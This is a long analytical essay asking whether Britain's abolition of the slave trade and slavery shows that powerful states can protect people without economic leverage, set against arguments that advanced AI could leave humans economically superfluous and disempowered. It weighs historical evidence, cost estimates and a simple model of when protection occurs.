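# What British abolition can show about protecting economically superfluous people under advanced AI

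## British abolition and the fear of becoming economically unnecessary

Britain outlawed its trade in enslaved people in 1807 and ended slavery itself in most of its colonies between 1834 and 1838. The first step is strictly called abolition and the second emancipation, but "British abolition" here covers both. The people Parliament freed lived an ocean away and had no vote in Britain. Britain, a great power, legislated in their favour and made considerable sacrifices to do so.

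British abolition has recently become relevant to a debate about artificial intelligence. Several writers argue that states and firms treat ordinary people tolerably well because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this treatment will worsen once machines can do the work. Abolition looks like a counterexample. Whether it is one depends on details of both the history and the argument, and few people know the two equally well.

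### Slavery in the British Caribbean

Under chattel slavery, the law treats a person as movable property that an owner can buy, sell or leave in a will. In the British Caribbean, enslaved people were mainly used to produce sugar. *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean* (Burnard 2023) traces the large integrated plantation to Barbados between the 1640s and the 1660s, where rich planters borrowed from London merchants to build mills and import African captives. On each estate, dozens or hundreds of enslaved people both grew the cane and turned it into sugar. By the 1720s, these plantations dominated Jamaica too. Owners put enslaved people and livestock under one heading when they listed their property.

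The work killed enslaved people faster than they had children. In Barbados, deaths exceeded births by 2.8% of the enslaved population a year in the second quarter of the eighteenth century and by 4.8% a year in the third. In Jamaica the figure rose from 2.5% to 3.4%. Planters made up the loss by buying more captives. According to Burnard, traders landed about two million people in the British Caribbean during the century and shipped roughly 120,000 of them on to other colonies, yet the enslaved population in 1800 was only 591,000. Planters used whippings to force people to work, and the authorities responded to revolts with terror. After the Jamaican rising of 1760, known as Tacky's revolt, they burned one captured rebel alive. Slavery made the owners very rich. In 1774 average wealth per white person in the islands was about £1,000, more than ten times the figure for England and Wales.

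### Who sat in Parliament and who voted

Enslaved people had no representative at Westminster, while their owners had many. The planters, merchants and allied members of Parliament who defended colonial slavery were known as the West India interest, and some of them owned very large numbers of people. James Blair, who sat in the Commons from 1818 to 1830 and again from 1837 to 1841, owned 1,298 people in Berbice, in what is now Guyana, according to the official returns for 1819 used in *Slave Registers and British Guiana*. He was an absentee who drew his income from across the Atlantic. Planters also placed allies in the Commons through "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a patron could in effect choose the member.

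A seat in the Commons required landed property worth £600 a year for a county member and £300 for a borough member. The unelected House of Lords had to agree to any bill. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, estimates that about 11% of adult men could vote before the Act and 18% after it. Women and people under twenty-one, who could not vote in the reformed system, made up around three-quarters of the population (Spychal 2026, *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform*). So even after reform, fewer than one person in twenty could vote.

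The Reform Act was less democratic than its reputation suggests. It gave the vote in towns to householders paying £10 a year in rent, which excluded most working men, and it took the vote away from many people who already had it. In Maldon, a borough in Essex, for example, the electorate fell from over 3,000 to 716. The Act also expressly limited the vote to "male persons" for the first time. It mattered for slavery because it redistributed seats in Parliament. It abolished most rotten boroughs and gave 63 seats to the growing industrial towns, Salmon notes, though it strengthened the landed counties by almost as much. The Parliament that ended slavery therefore answered to a small, propertied, male electorate, almost none of whom stood to gain their own freedom by ending it.

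### From the 1787 committee to full freedom in 1838

The organised campaign began in 1787, when Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine of the twelve committee members were Quakers, according to Harmer's chronology of the campaign. Quakers could not become MPs, so the society's main spokesman was an evangelical Anglican, William Wilberforce. Sharp wanted to attack slavery itself, but his colleagues refused. They saw ending the trade as a first step towards ending slavery, according to UK Parliament's *1807 Abolition of the Slave Trade*. They also expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to keep their existing workers alive.

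Wilberforce first moved for abolition in May 1789, but in 1805 an abolition bill failed for the eleventh time in fifteen years. The abolitionists got their opportunity in 1806, when the government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying foreign territories. Wilberforce and his allies kept quiet about how far it reached, and their opponents understood too late to stop it. A general ban followed, passing the Lords by 100 to 34 and then, on 23 February 1807, the Commons by 283 to 16, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. It received royal assent on 25 March.

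Slavery continued, and the hope that planters would become kinder proved mistaken. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean, including the colonies newly taken from the Dutch, fell from 776,105 in 1807 to 664,970 in 1834, rising only in Barbados. The abolitionists regrouped in 1823 under Thomas Fowell Buxton, who asked the Commons for gradual emancipation and said it would not come quickly (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). The West India interest blocked him for the rest of the decade.

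A reforming Whig government took office in November 1830. In 1831 younger campaigners broke with gradualism and demanded immediate freedom. That Christmas about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. After reports of the brutal repression reached the Commons, some members argued that only immediate emancipation would prevent further bloodshed. In 1832, in the first election under the Reform Act, over 200 of the winning candidates had pledged to support immediate abolition.

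The Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833. Section 12, as printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, abolished slavery throughout the British colonies from 1 August 1834, although other provisions excluded the territories of the East India Company, Ceylon and Saint Helena. Owners received £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Most of these people were not yet free, because everyone aged six or over became an "apprenticed labourer", bound to serve whoever would otherwise have owned them. Under the Act, field workers had to work up to 45 hours a week until August 1840, while domestic servants and others were bound until August 1838. Apprenticeship actually ended for everyone on 1 August 1838.

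### The leverage argument

Leverage is the ability to make powerful actors worse off if they ignore you, by withholding labour, votes, taxes, custom or military service, or by revolt. People are economically superfluous when machines can do all their work more cheaply, so that no employer or state loses output without them. Economic usefulness and leverage do not always go together. A retired voter has leverage despite having no labour to sell. An enslaved cane cutter in Jamaica produced a great deal, but slow work, flight and rebellion were among the few ways he could make his owner worse off for mistreating him.

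The leverage argument connects British abolition to the fear of becoming economically unnecessary. The argument is that states and firms treat ordinary people well mainly because they need what those people supply, and that advanced AI would end this need and so erode good treatment. Advanced AI here means AI and robots that can do nearly all economically and militarily useful work at lower cost than people. Most of the dispute is over whether need is the main reason for good treatment, since nobody denies that it is one reason. AI already does a growing share of work, but people are not yet superfluous, since employers still pay for human labour in every part of the economy.

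Garfinkel (2021) gives an early and cautious version of this fear, about democracy in particular. *Is democracy a fad?* starts from the observation that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for perhaps two hundred. Garfinkel explains the change with a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because it subjects them to policies that commoners favour, and they give way when they fear those policies less or fear revolt more. In this theory, industrialisation made elites fear the policies less, because a factory is harder to divide among the poor than an estate, its owner can threaten to build elsewhere, and employers gain from tax-funded schools. It also made them fear revolt more, because crowded cities and mass armies made unrest more dangerous.

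Automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines might put down protests better than soldiers do. Garfinkel thinks elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for radical redistribution, which would no longer make the workforce more productive. He assumes that something like complete automation will arrive eventually, but his argument doesn't depend on a date. He would bet that democracy will decline over centuries, though he warns that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm. His prediction is only about democracy, and a state that stops holding elections can still feed people.

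*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the reasoning from elections to the economy, culture and the state together, in six claims. Large social systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing inherent in them guarantees this. People keep the systems aligned with their preferences through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. If the systems come to rely less on people, both controls weaken. AI will also pursue existing harmful incentives more efficiently than people have. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies spend their profits on lobbying. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case cannot secure their own survival.

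The account of the state bears most directly on abolition. Governments have needed citizens for tax revenue, and so had reason to make them productive. They have also needed soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it, and officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. AI could take over each of these roles. Competition between firms and between states would be enough to drive adoption, so the account doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capability or on AI that schemes against its makers. It does depend on AI becoming a better substitute for human thought across nearly all work, whereas earlier machines replaced people only at particular tasks.

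Kulveit and colleagues also see a weakness in the obvious remedy of taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. This would relieve poverty, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living when it no longer needed their taxes. Any security they had would depend on the state's continued willingness to pay.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues bluntly that powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons: people generate taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power through votes or credible threats. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Firms would stop hiring, states would have no financial reason to fund schools, and a government that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind rivals that did not.

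The Intelligence Curse draws its evidence from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend little on their people's work and taxes. Economists call the frequent result the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo, it reports, has minerals worth over $24 trillion in the ground, while an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. On this view, AI could be worse than oil, because oil runs out and still takes people to extract and guard.

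Drago and Laine acknowledge, however, that rentier states do not all behave alike. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head and were both very poor in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, the number of children who died young fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers facing a credible threat of revolt buy peace with welfare, which would mean that Omanis did have leverage over their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect people under advanced AI, since surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless, and a ruler can always take concessions back.

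Norway fits the pattern less well. It has a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.7 trillion and some of the highest living standards in the world, which Drago and Laine credit to the strong democracy and honest bureaucracy it had built before it found oil. But by their own figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norwegian state revenue and mining about a third of Congo's, so dependence on resources can hardly explain the gulf between the two countries. And since most of Norway's revenue comes from elsewhere, its experience doesn't show what a good democracy does when it can manage without its people's work.

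Drago and Laine do not regard the outcome as inevitable. They accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change, and they propose spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democracy. But they claim that incentives win in the long run. British abolition is a good test of that claim, because a powerful state acted for people who could neither vote out its government nor, on most accounts, defeat its army. However, those people were also the workforce of a valuable industry, and their advocates were British subjects who could put pressure on the state themselves. Did Britain protect people without leverage because enough of its citizens thought it right, and would it have done the same if nobody had needed those people's labour?

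## The argument from abolition and how much one case can prove

The argument from abolition is the reply that British abolition shows that powerful societies can protect people who have no leverage over them, even against their own interests. Historians have disputed for decades why Britain acted, and believers in moral progress often cite abolition as proof that conscience can overcome self-interest. But no prominent writer on AI seems to have argued from British abolition that people will be safe after machines take over their work.

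The nearest thing concerns American slavery. The Michigan Review's *The AI Takeover, or Lack Thereof*, an article in a student publication, points out that cotton was selling well in 1860 and that an enslaved young man cost about $800, less than three years' wages for a free labourer. Slavery still ended long before it stopped paying, and the article's explanation is that people made it stop. Jenny Martinez, a legal scholar, makes a similar point about the Atlantic slave trade in Boston Review. She argues that people and nations who had come to see the trade as a violation of human rights wiped it out on purpose, at great cost to themselves. Applied to British abolition and then to AI, the reasoning would go like this:

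1. Enslaved people in the British colonies had little leverage over Britain.
2. Britain nevertheless banned the trade in them and then freed them.
3. This cost Britain a great deal, and Britons knew it.
4. Britain did it mainly because enough Britons thought slavery wrong.
5. Under advanced AI, powerful actors would respond in the same way to people who had lost their leverage.
6. Therefore, powerful actors would go on protecting those people.

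Someone could accept all of this argument's historical claims and still doubt that whoever controls advanced AI would behave like the British Parliament. The fifth premise is much easier to defend with "could" in place of "would", but then the conclusion is only that protection is possible.

### Two versions of the leverage argument

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and predicts that a state living on taxes from AI would lose its incentive to attend to citizens' needs. Taken literally, this is the strong claim that the powerful protect only those they need, and one true counterexample would refute it.

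The strong claim is hard to defend even without the evidence from abolition. *Token Taxes* lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in child deaths there after 1971. Even if fear of revolt explains that fall, as Eibl and Hertog argue, Oman's rulers protected people whose work they didn't need, so the claim has to be about leverage in general, not just usefulness. Abolition tests only this revised claim. The enslaved were valuable workers, so their case can't show directly what happens to people whose work nobody needs.

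Few careful writers hold the strong claim. Duvenaud thinks it plausible that people could keep a small share of a machine economy forever, and says he has no decisive story in which they lose it, but he worries that they would be very vulnerable. This is the weaker claim, that protection without leverage is unreliable, and one case is little evidence against it. Even if a government that no longer needs its people has a 99% chance of continuing to protect them in any given year, the chance that protection lasts a century is only about 37% (0.99^100). Someone who holds the weaker claim would therefore expect to find some examples of protection without leverage, and a famous example would be consistent with that claim.

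### What the campaign cost Britain

The best-known estimate of Britain's sacrifice comes from the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. They put the cost of the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade at roughly 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. To get this figure, they added up eight kinds of loss to Britain itself, each averaged per year over the sixty years.

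| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Income given up from trading in captives and supplying other traders | 0.55% |
| Fewer British goods sold in West Africa | 0.17% |
| Fewer British goods sold in the British West Indies | 0.54% |
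| Loss of business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78%, but the eight lines add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the line for West African exports, so they may have left that line out of the total, perhaps to avoid counting the same goods twice.

Only the first two lines are money the government spent, and together they come to 0.14% of national income, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the rest is business Britain would have done if it had kept trading in people and importing them to its colonies. Those losses have to be estimated, and Kaufmann and Pape don't show how they calculated each one. If the trade figures are lost sales rather than lost profits, the real sacrifice was well below 1.8%, because a Lancashire manufacturer who could no longer sell cloth to slave traders could sell some of it elsewhere,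 and the ships could carry other cargoes.

How impressive the sacrifice looks depends on which figure one uses. Kaufmann and Pape compare it with modern development aid. Between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in untied aid, which recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods. The full estimate for abolition is nearly eight times as large, though only part of it was direct government spending. But the percentages leave out about 5,000 British deaths, most from disease, and the danger of war. Britain's searches of foreign ships caused years of friction with France and a war scare with the United States in 1841, and in 1850 Britain fought a short undeclared war against Brazil.

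Britons seem to have known that abolition was expensive. In a 1789 petition against the slave trade, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa. The West India interest publicised the likely costs at every step. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that kept out foreign sugar, much of it grown by enslaved people, cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year.

But there was a limit to what they would pay. In 1846 Parliament voted to equalise the sugar duties, and cheaper slave-grown sugar came in. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, which uses monthly prices and import volumes from 1840 to 1853, finds that British consumers gained considerably from the increased trade with slave economies. According to Kaufmann and Pape, by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, close to the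 peak of the 1780s, mainly because of the new British demand for sugar. British shoppers were therefore helping to finance the slave trade while their government paid for naval patrols to stop it.

The patrols themselves survived parliamentary votes on whether to end them. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), an economist's blog post on Marginal Revolution, describes research by Gwee and Tan on those votes. Principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor explaining support for the patrols, which Britain kept up even during the Crimean War. This is good evidence of sincere motives, though it concerns the cheapest part of the policy. The 0.05% in the first line of the table covers the whole suppression effort, including diplomacy and courts.

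### Who paid the £20 million

The largest single payment was the £20 million compensation of 1833. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt at £800 million, or about 225% of national income, so the compensation was between 5% and 6% of one year's national income. It was also about 40% of the government's annual budget. Forecasters at the time expected it to require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years.

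British taxpayers bore this cost, and slave owners received the money. Many of the owners lived in Britain, so a good part of the £20 million moved from one group of Britons to another. The payment was a real burden on taxpayers but a much smaller loss to the nation as a whole. Most of the taxpayers could not vote, so they had no direct say in the decision.

Most abolitionist leaders opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person, and working-class radicals objected to being taxed for the benefit of rich planters. According to Kaufmann and Pape, compensation passed largely because Parliament was still full of upper-class men who did not want to set a precedent against private property. The powerful people with most to lose were therefore paid to accept the change. The sacrifice was still real, but it was not a case of an elite nobly giving up its own wealth.

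### Did Britain have something to gain?

Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) is the classic case that Britain's slave economy was healthy when Britain chose to destroy it. This matters because ending slavery would have been no great sacrifice if it was already failing. The free-market foundation FEE summarises Drescher and like-minded historians as finding that slavery and the slave trade were most profitable, and most important to the British economy, just when they became controversial after the mid-1780s. Figures that Kaufmann and Pape take from Drescher and others support this. British ships carried 52% of the captives transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. In the thirty-five years after the ban on the slave trade, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while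 that of competing slave economies more than tripled.

Drescher was answering Eric Williams, a historian and later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Williams argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition served British industrial capitalism, which had outgrown the old system of protected colonial trade. The book has been very influential, especially in the Caribbean. The New York Review of Books reports that at commemorations from England to Guyana, Williams's followers scorned any suggestion that Britain had freed the enslaved for humanitarian reasons. Kaufmann and Pape say that historians now regard the claim of decline as discredited, at least for the period before 1807. The claim has more force for emancipation, since falling sugar prices had hurt the once-rich planters by the 1830s, as Hurst Publishers' *Remembering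 Abolition* notes. *Remembering Abolition* also describes a strategic motive for the earlier ban on the slave trade. The lawyer James Stephen presented the ban as a weapon against France because it would let Britain claim a right to search ships in the Atlantic.

A more recent test partly supports Williams. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, studied how members of Parliament voted in 1833 on compensation and the terms of apprenticeship. Members with industrial interests were significantly more likely to take the anti-slavery side, and slave owners were more likely to oppose it, as Williams would have expected. But Williams also thought that industrialists wanted to end colonial monopolies, and Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence that members' views on free trade drove their votes. They found instead that industrialists had little to lose. Only one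 manufacturer in Parliament had links to West Indian plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests.

Money can't explain the whole pattern, since nobles were not keen on abolition even though only 7% of members with noble titles had links to slave ownership. Figueroa and Fouka also compared the language of members' speeches. Industrialists spoke more often of harm and fairness, on other subjects as well as slavery, while aristocrats did so less often. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that values and economic interest both mattered. This gives the argument from abolition mixed support, because conscience did move votes but was strongest among men who had little to lose by acting on it.

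Abolitionists also had moral motives other than concern for the enslaved. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the most committed abolitionists, mainly Protestants outside the Church of England, wanted above all to reform their own country. Many believed that God punished nations for their sins. In 1807 James Stephen explained Britain's wartime troubles by telling readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's wrath. A person who frees others partly to save his own nation from destruction is still acting on a moral belief, but he may not do the same for people whose suffering carries no such threat.

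### The cases that people remember

In 1808 Thomas Clarkson, one of the founders of the 1787 committee, published a history of the campaign that had just succeeded. According to Gresham College, he presented abolition as the result of heroic political struggle and disinterested Christian morality. Campaigners wrote the early history of abolition themselves, and people remember that history because the campaign succeeded.

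This makes abolition weak evidence about how often groups without leverage gain protection. Suppose that twenty such groups each have a 5% chance of gaining it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People would probably have an inspiring example to point to, even though each group had a 95% chance of being abandoned. Estimating the odds requires counting the failures too, and Kaufmann and Pape begin with several. The United States did not bomb Auschwitz when it had the opportunity, it left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers, and nobody rescued the people of Cambodia. They chose to study Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They also warn that testing a theory on the single case it was built from can't show how widely it applies.

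Other countries' abolitions provide a better comparison, and most of them owed much to people other than moral campaigners. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves by revolution. France abolished slavery in its empire in 1794, largely to keep the colony, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. The revolution of 1848 ended French slavery for good, and republican ideals mattered more that time. Russia's tsar freed the serfs in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War had convinced him that serfdom made the country weak. Rulers in Prussia and Austria had also ended serfdom in response to military defeat or danger. Spain gave up slavery in Cuba when a war of independence there made it a military liability, although Spanish abolitionists had also gained influence as civil liberties expanded.

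*The AI Takeover, or Lack Thereof* overstates how well the American case fits its argument. Slavery in the United States did end while it was still profitable, but ending it took a civil war. In the 1780s, the states that passed emancipation laws were exactly those where Black people made up less than 6% of the population, and where slavery therefore mattered least to the economy. In 1861 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment to protect slavery in the South permanently, hoping to keep the country together. Two years later Lincoln justified the Emancipation Proclamation as a war measure, and it did turn people who had worked for the Confederacy into Union soldiers.

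In these countries, resistance, war and foreign pressure often mattered as much as values, and sometimes more. But much of the foreign pressure was British, which favours the argument from abolition. The British navy forced Brazil to stop importing captives in 1850, and Britain pressed the Ottoman Empire to end most of its slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the remaining Atlantic slave trade. One country's change in values can therefore protect people far outside its borders if that country is strong enough. However, the other abolitions that Britain's change caused are not independent evidence that such changes are common.

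### Was abolition bound to happen?

Many people would reply that slavery was so obviously wrong that it had to end sooner or later, and that societies will likewise come to see abandoning superfluous people as wrong. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill disputes the first claim, arguing that values are more fragile and more dependent on chance than they seem, and that slavery could have lasted into the present. Much of his evidence comes from Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, who discussed the question on 80,000 Hours.

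Brown thinks that abolition was very unlikely. Slavery had been normal for most of recorded history, and there were no organised movements against slavery as such before the eighteenth century. The Atlantic slave system was still profitable in the nineteenth. Brown knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. He also says that ideals were not enough, because important people had to find abolition useful as well. He compares slavery to fossil fuels, which are likewise taken for granted in much of the economy. Most of the abolitionists' contemporaries would have agreed that abolition was unlikely. According to the campaign group History Reclaimed, Adam Smith expected the human love of domination to make slavery permanent.

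Brown admits that nobody can prove this, since the nineteenth century can't be rerun without the abolitionists. Figueroa and Fouka offer evidence for a more predictable process. They collected about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and compared over 9,000 parishes. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. They found that places that industrialised petitioned more. If industry reliably gave power to people who had liberal values and little stake in slavery, then abolition was less of an accident than Brown believes. But industry explains who was available to join a movement better than it explains why a handful of Quakers and Anglicans started one in 1787.

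Contingency weakens both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. If abolition needed an unusual combination of religious revival, political crisis and skilled organisers, a forecaster can't assume that the next group without leverage will be as lucky. Anyone making the argument from abolition then has to defend its fifth premise by showing that something similar is likely under advanced AI. But contingency also counts against the view that incentives always decide the outcome. A forecaster in 1780 who looked only at profits would have predicted that British slavery would continue, and would have been wrong within a lifetime. Abolition is a reason to be less confident about the future in general, and to think that deliberate campaigns can matter.

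### The protection condition

A simple model helps to separate the things that the argument from abolition runs together. According to the protection condition, powerful actors protect a group when

m·B + L + K > C.

Here B is the benefit of protection to the group, and m is the weight that the powerful give to the group's welfare compared with their own. L is the harm that the group can do to the powerful if the powerful refuse protection, K is the harm that the group's defenders can do to them, and C is the cost of protection. Everything except m is measured in the same units, such as pounds. The model treats the powerful as one actor who compares costs and benefits. No Parliament has ever worked that way, but the model is precise enough to show where people disagree.

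The best measure of the weight m is what people will give up. If m is 0.02, the powerful will sacrifice 2p so that someone in the group can gain £1. Professed beliefs are a poor guide to m, which can be close to zero even when most people think the group's treatment is wrong. In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown stresses the gap between holding an ideal and feeling compelled to act on it, and describes people who were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing. Kaufmann and Pape report that most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, decades before there was significant demand to end it.

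Because m multiplies B, even slight concern can be enough to protect a group when the benefit is large and the cost small. Suppose protecting a group is worth £100 billion to its members and costs the powerful £2 billion. If neither the group nor its defenders can do any harm, the powerful will protect it only when m is above 0.02. With an m of 0.01, their concern is worth £1 billion, and threats would have to make up the remaining £1 billion of the cost. If the cost fell to £500 million, concern alone would be enough. The hopeful view of advanced AI relies on the cost being this low relative to the benefit, since a very rich society might be able to support everyone for a tiny share of its income.

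L is the group's own leverage, while K depends on other people's leverage. British campaigners could vote, petition and refuse to buy sugar on behalf of people who could do none of these things in Britain. Kulveit and colleagues list boycotts, strikes and the choice of employer among the ways people now steer the economy, and expect AI to weaken them. Firms could replace workers who refused to do something harmful, and consumers would have comparatively less money to withhold. This would lower L for everyone. It would also lower K, unless the group's defenders had some source of power besides their work and spending.

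C is a net cost, so it falls if the powerful gain something from giving protection, such as national prestige or relief from the fear of God's anger. It also includes the value of whatever else they could have done with the same resources. Duvenaud expects goods and services to become very cheap at first, which would keep C low for a while. Later, he thinks, people might have to compete with machines for land or energy, and an acre that supports one family might look like a scandalous waste when it could run millions of artificial minds. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that the Earth holds a negligible share of the resources available in space, so an advanced civilisation that left people half of it would give up only a tiny fraction of its resources.

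In the strong version of the leverage argument, m is zero. In the weaker version, m is positive, but m·B will often be less than C once L and K are gone. Parliament's votes show that the whole left-hand side was greater than C in 1807 and 1833, but not how much of it was m·B, because enslaved people were rebelling and campaigners were winning elections at the same time.

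## Why it mattered that enslaved people's labour was valuable

The people Parliament freed did work worth a great deal of money, and the value of that work helped them in several ways. People made superfluous by machines would have none of that help. Britain's willingness to give up a valuable workforce therefore does not by itself show that it would look after people whom nobody has any reason to exploit.

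### What the commissioners thought a person was worth

Because owners received compensation, the government had to put a price on everyone it freed. Section 45 of the Act (Irish Statute Book) required the commissioners to find the average price of an enslaved person in each colony over the eight years to the end of 1830, leaving out sales with special conditions that affected the price. They multiplied each average by the number of people on the colony's register and divided the £20 million among the colonies in proportion to the results.

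The prices varied between colonies. Buyers had paid an average of £120 for a person in British Guiana and £50 in Jamaica, according to Stabroek News' *Britain's debt to slavery* (2013). British Guiana held one in eight of the enslaved people in the Caribbean, but its owners collected over a quarter of the compensation paid there. Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022) attributes the difference to the soil, which planters had exhausted in older colonies such as Jamaica and Barbados, so the same work produced more in newer ones. The commissioners valued a person in Mauritius at £69 14s 3d and a person in the Virgin Islands at less than half that.

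Compensation covered only part of the market value of the people freed, and owners had to recover the rest, if they could, from the years of apprenticeship. Owners in Mauritius received about £31 per person, or 44% of the assessed price. Since the Act divided the money in proportion to value, the rate should have been similar everywhere, which implies a total market value of around £45 million. *The Price of Emancipation* (Draper 2010) records that the owner of one estate in British Guiana received £24,157 for 464 people, or £52 each. In the Bahamas, where the plantation system had collapsed by 1800, the average was less than £13, calculated from the totals in *Slave-owners' Compensation* (Saunders 2019).

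Within each colony, a person's price depended on the work they could do. Valuers sorted people by occupation, and Caribbean Family History's *Allocation of Compensation* lists two further categories: children under six, and the "aged and infirm or otherwise non-effective". People in this last category were the closest equivalent in a slave society to economically superfluous people. Colonial lawmakers knew that some owners "freed" such people to avoid feeding them. From 1739, Barbados required owners to pay the parish £50 towards the support of each person they freed.

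### Why owners kept people alive, and how far

An owner who had paid £120 for a worker did not have a very strong financial reason to keep that worker alive. Saunders cites estimates that raising a child to the working age of fourteen cost £112 in Jamaica and £168 in Demerara, part of British Guiana. Both figures are well above the average price of an enslaved person in the same colony. The comparison is rough because the averages include infants and old people, and a healthy young adult cost more. But if the ratio was similar before 1807, planters had a financial motive to work adults to death and buy replacements. After 1807 they could no longer import replacements, and the enslaved population still fell.

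Economic value therefore protected people only in so far as they were expensive to replace, and it protected only what the owner could sell. During slavery, many owners gave pregnant women and new mothers lighter work or extra provisions, because the child would belong to them. The Act freed children under six outright, and many planters then withdrew these concessions and expected the women to do their usual work. The planters may have acted partly out of spite over emancipation. Still, the leverage argument would predict this change, since the mothers' needs were the same but planters no longer had a financial interest in their babies.

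The value of enslaved people's labour also helped them by making their freedom look affordable to the government. The preamble to the Act, reproduced in Milestone Documents' *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies*, refers to "promoting the industry" of the people it freed. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* explains that employers had to supply food, clothing, lodging and medicine during apprenticeship. After that, ministers expected freed people to live on wages. They worried a good deal that people would leave the plantations to farm for themselves, but hardly worried that the Treasury would have to feed 800,000 people indefinitely.

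### The promise that free labour would be cheaper

Some opponents of slavery argued that owners would gain from ending it. Adam Smith had argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that free workers cost less in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no motive except to eat as much and work as little as possible. An employer of free workers would also avoid the expense of raising children and supporting the old. Saunders reports that many leading economists of the period thought slavery inefficient and expected paying wages to cost less than keeping enslaved people. Smith thought, however, that Caribbean sugar was so profitable that planters could afford slave labour even if it was wasteful.

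In the 1820s James Cropper, a Quaker merchant in Liverpool, turned the idea into a political programme. He claimed that West Indian slavery survived only because tariffs protected its sugar from cheaper sugar grown by free workers in India. If Parliament removed the protection, he argued, slavery would fail by itself. Cropper imported Indian goods, and his opponents pointed out that he stood to profit from the change.

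Slave owners were not convinced that free labour was cheaper. According to *Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, Wilberforce told his constituents just before the ban on the slave trade that most established West Indian proprietors sincerely believed abolition would reduce their gains. If planters had thought free labour cheaper, they could have freed their workers at any time and hired them back, but almost none did.

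Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he put the government's plan to the Commons in 1833. Seymour Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment*, which takes its title from Stanley's phrase, shows how anti-slavery politicians, officials and pamphleteers used the new social sciences to defend their position. Economic argument offered common ground to people who would never agree about morality, and it seemed likely to calm a bitter dispute.

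The results disappointed them. Yearly sugar production in the British West Indies fell by 36% between 1839 and 1846, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative, a British educational project, and half of Jamaica's plantations went out of business. Many freed people preferred to grow their own food, and those who stayed on the estates wanted better pay. Output held up better in Barbados and Antigua, where planters owned nearly all the land and freed people had few other ways to make a living. Equalising the sugar duties from 1846 had the opposite effect to the one Cropper had predicted, because slave-grown sugar undersold sugar grown by free workers in British colonies.

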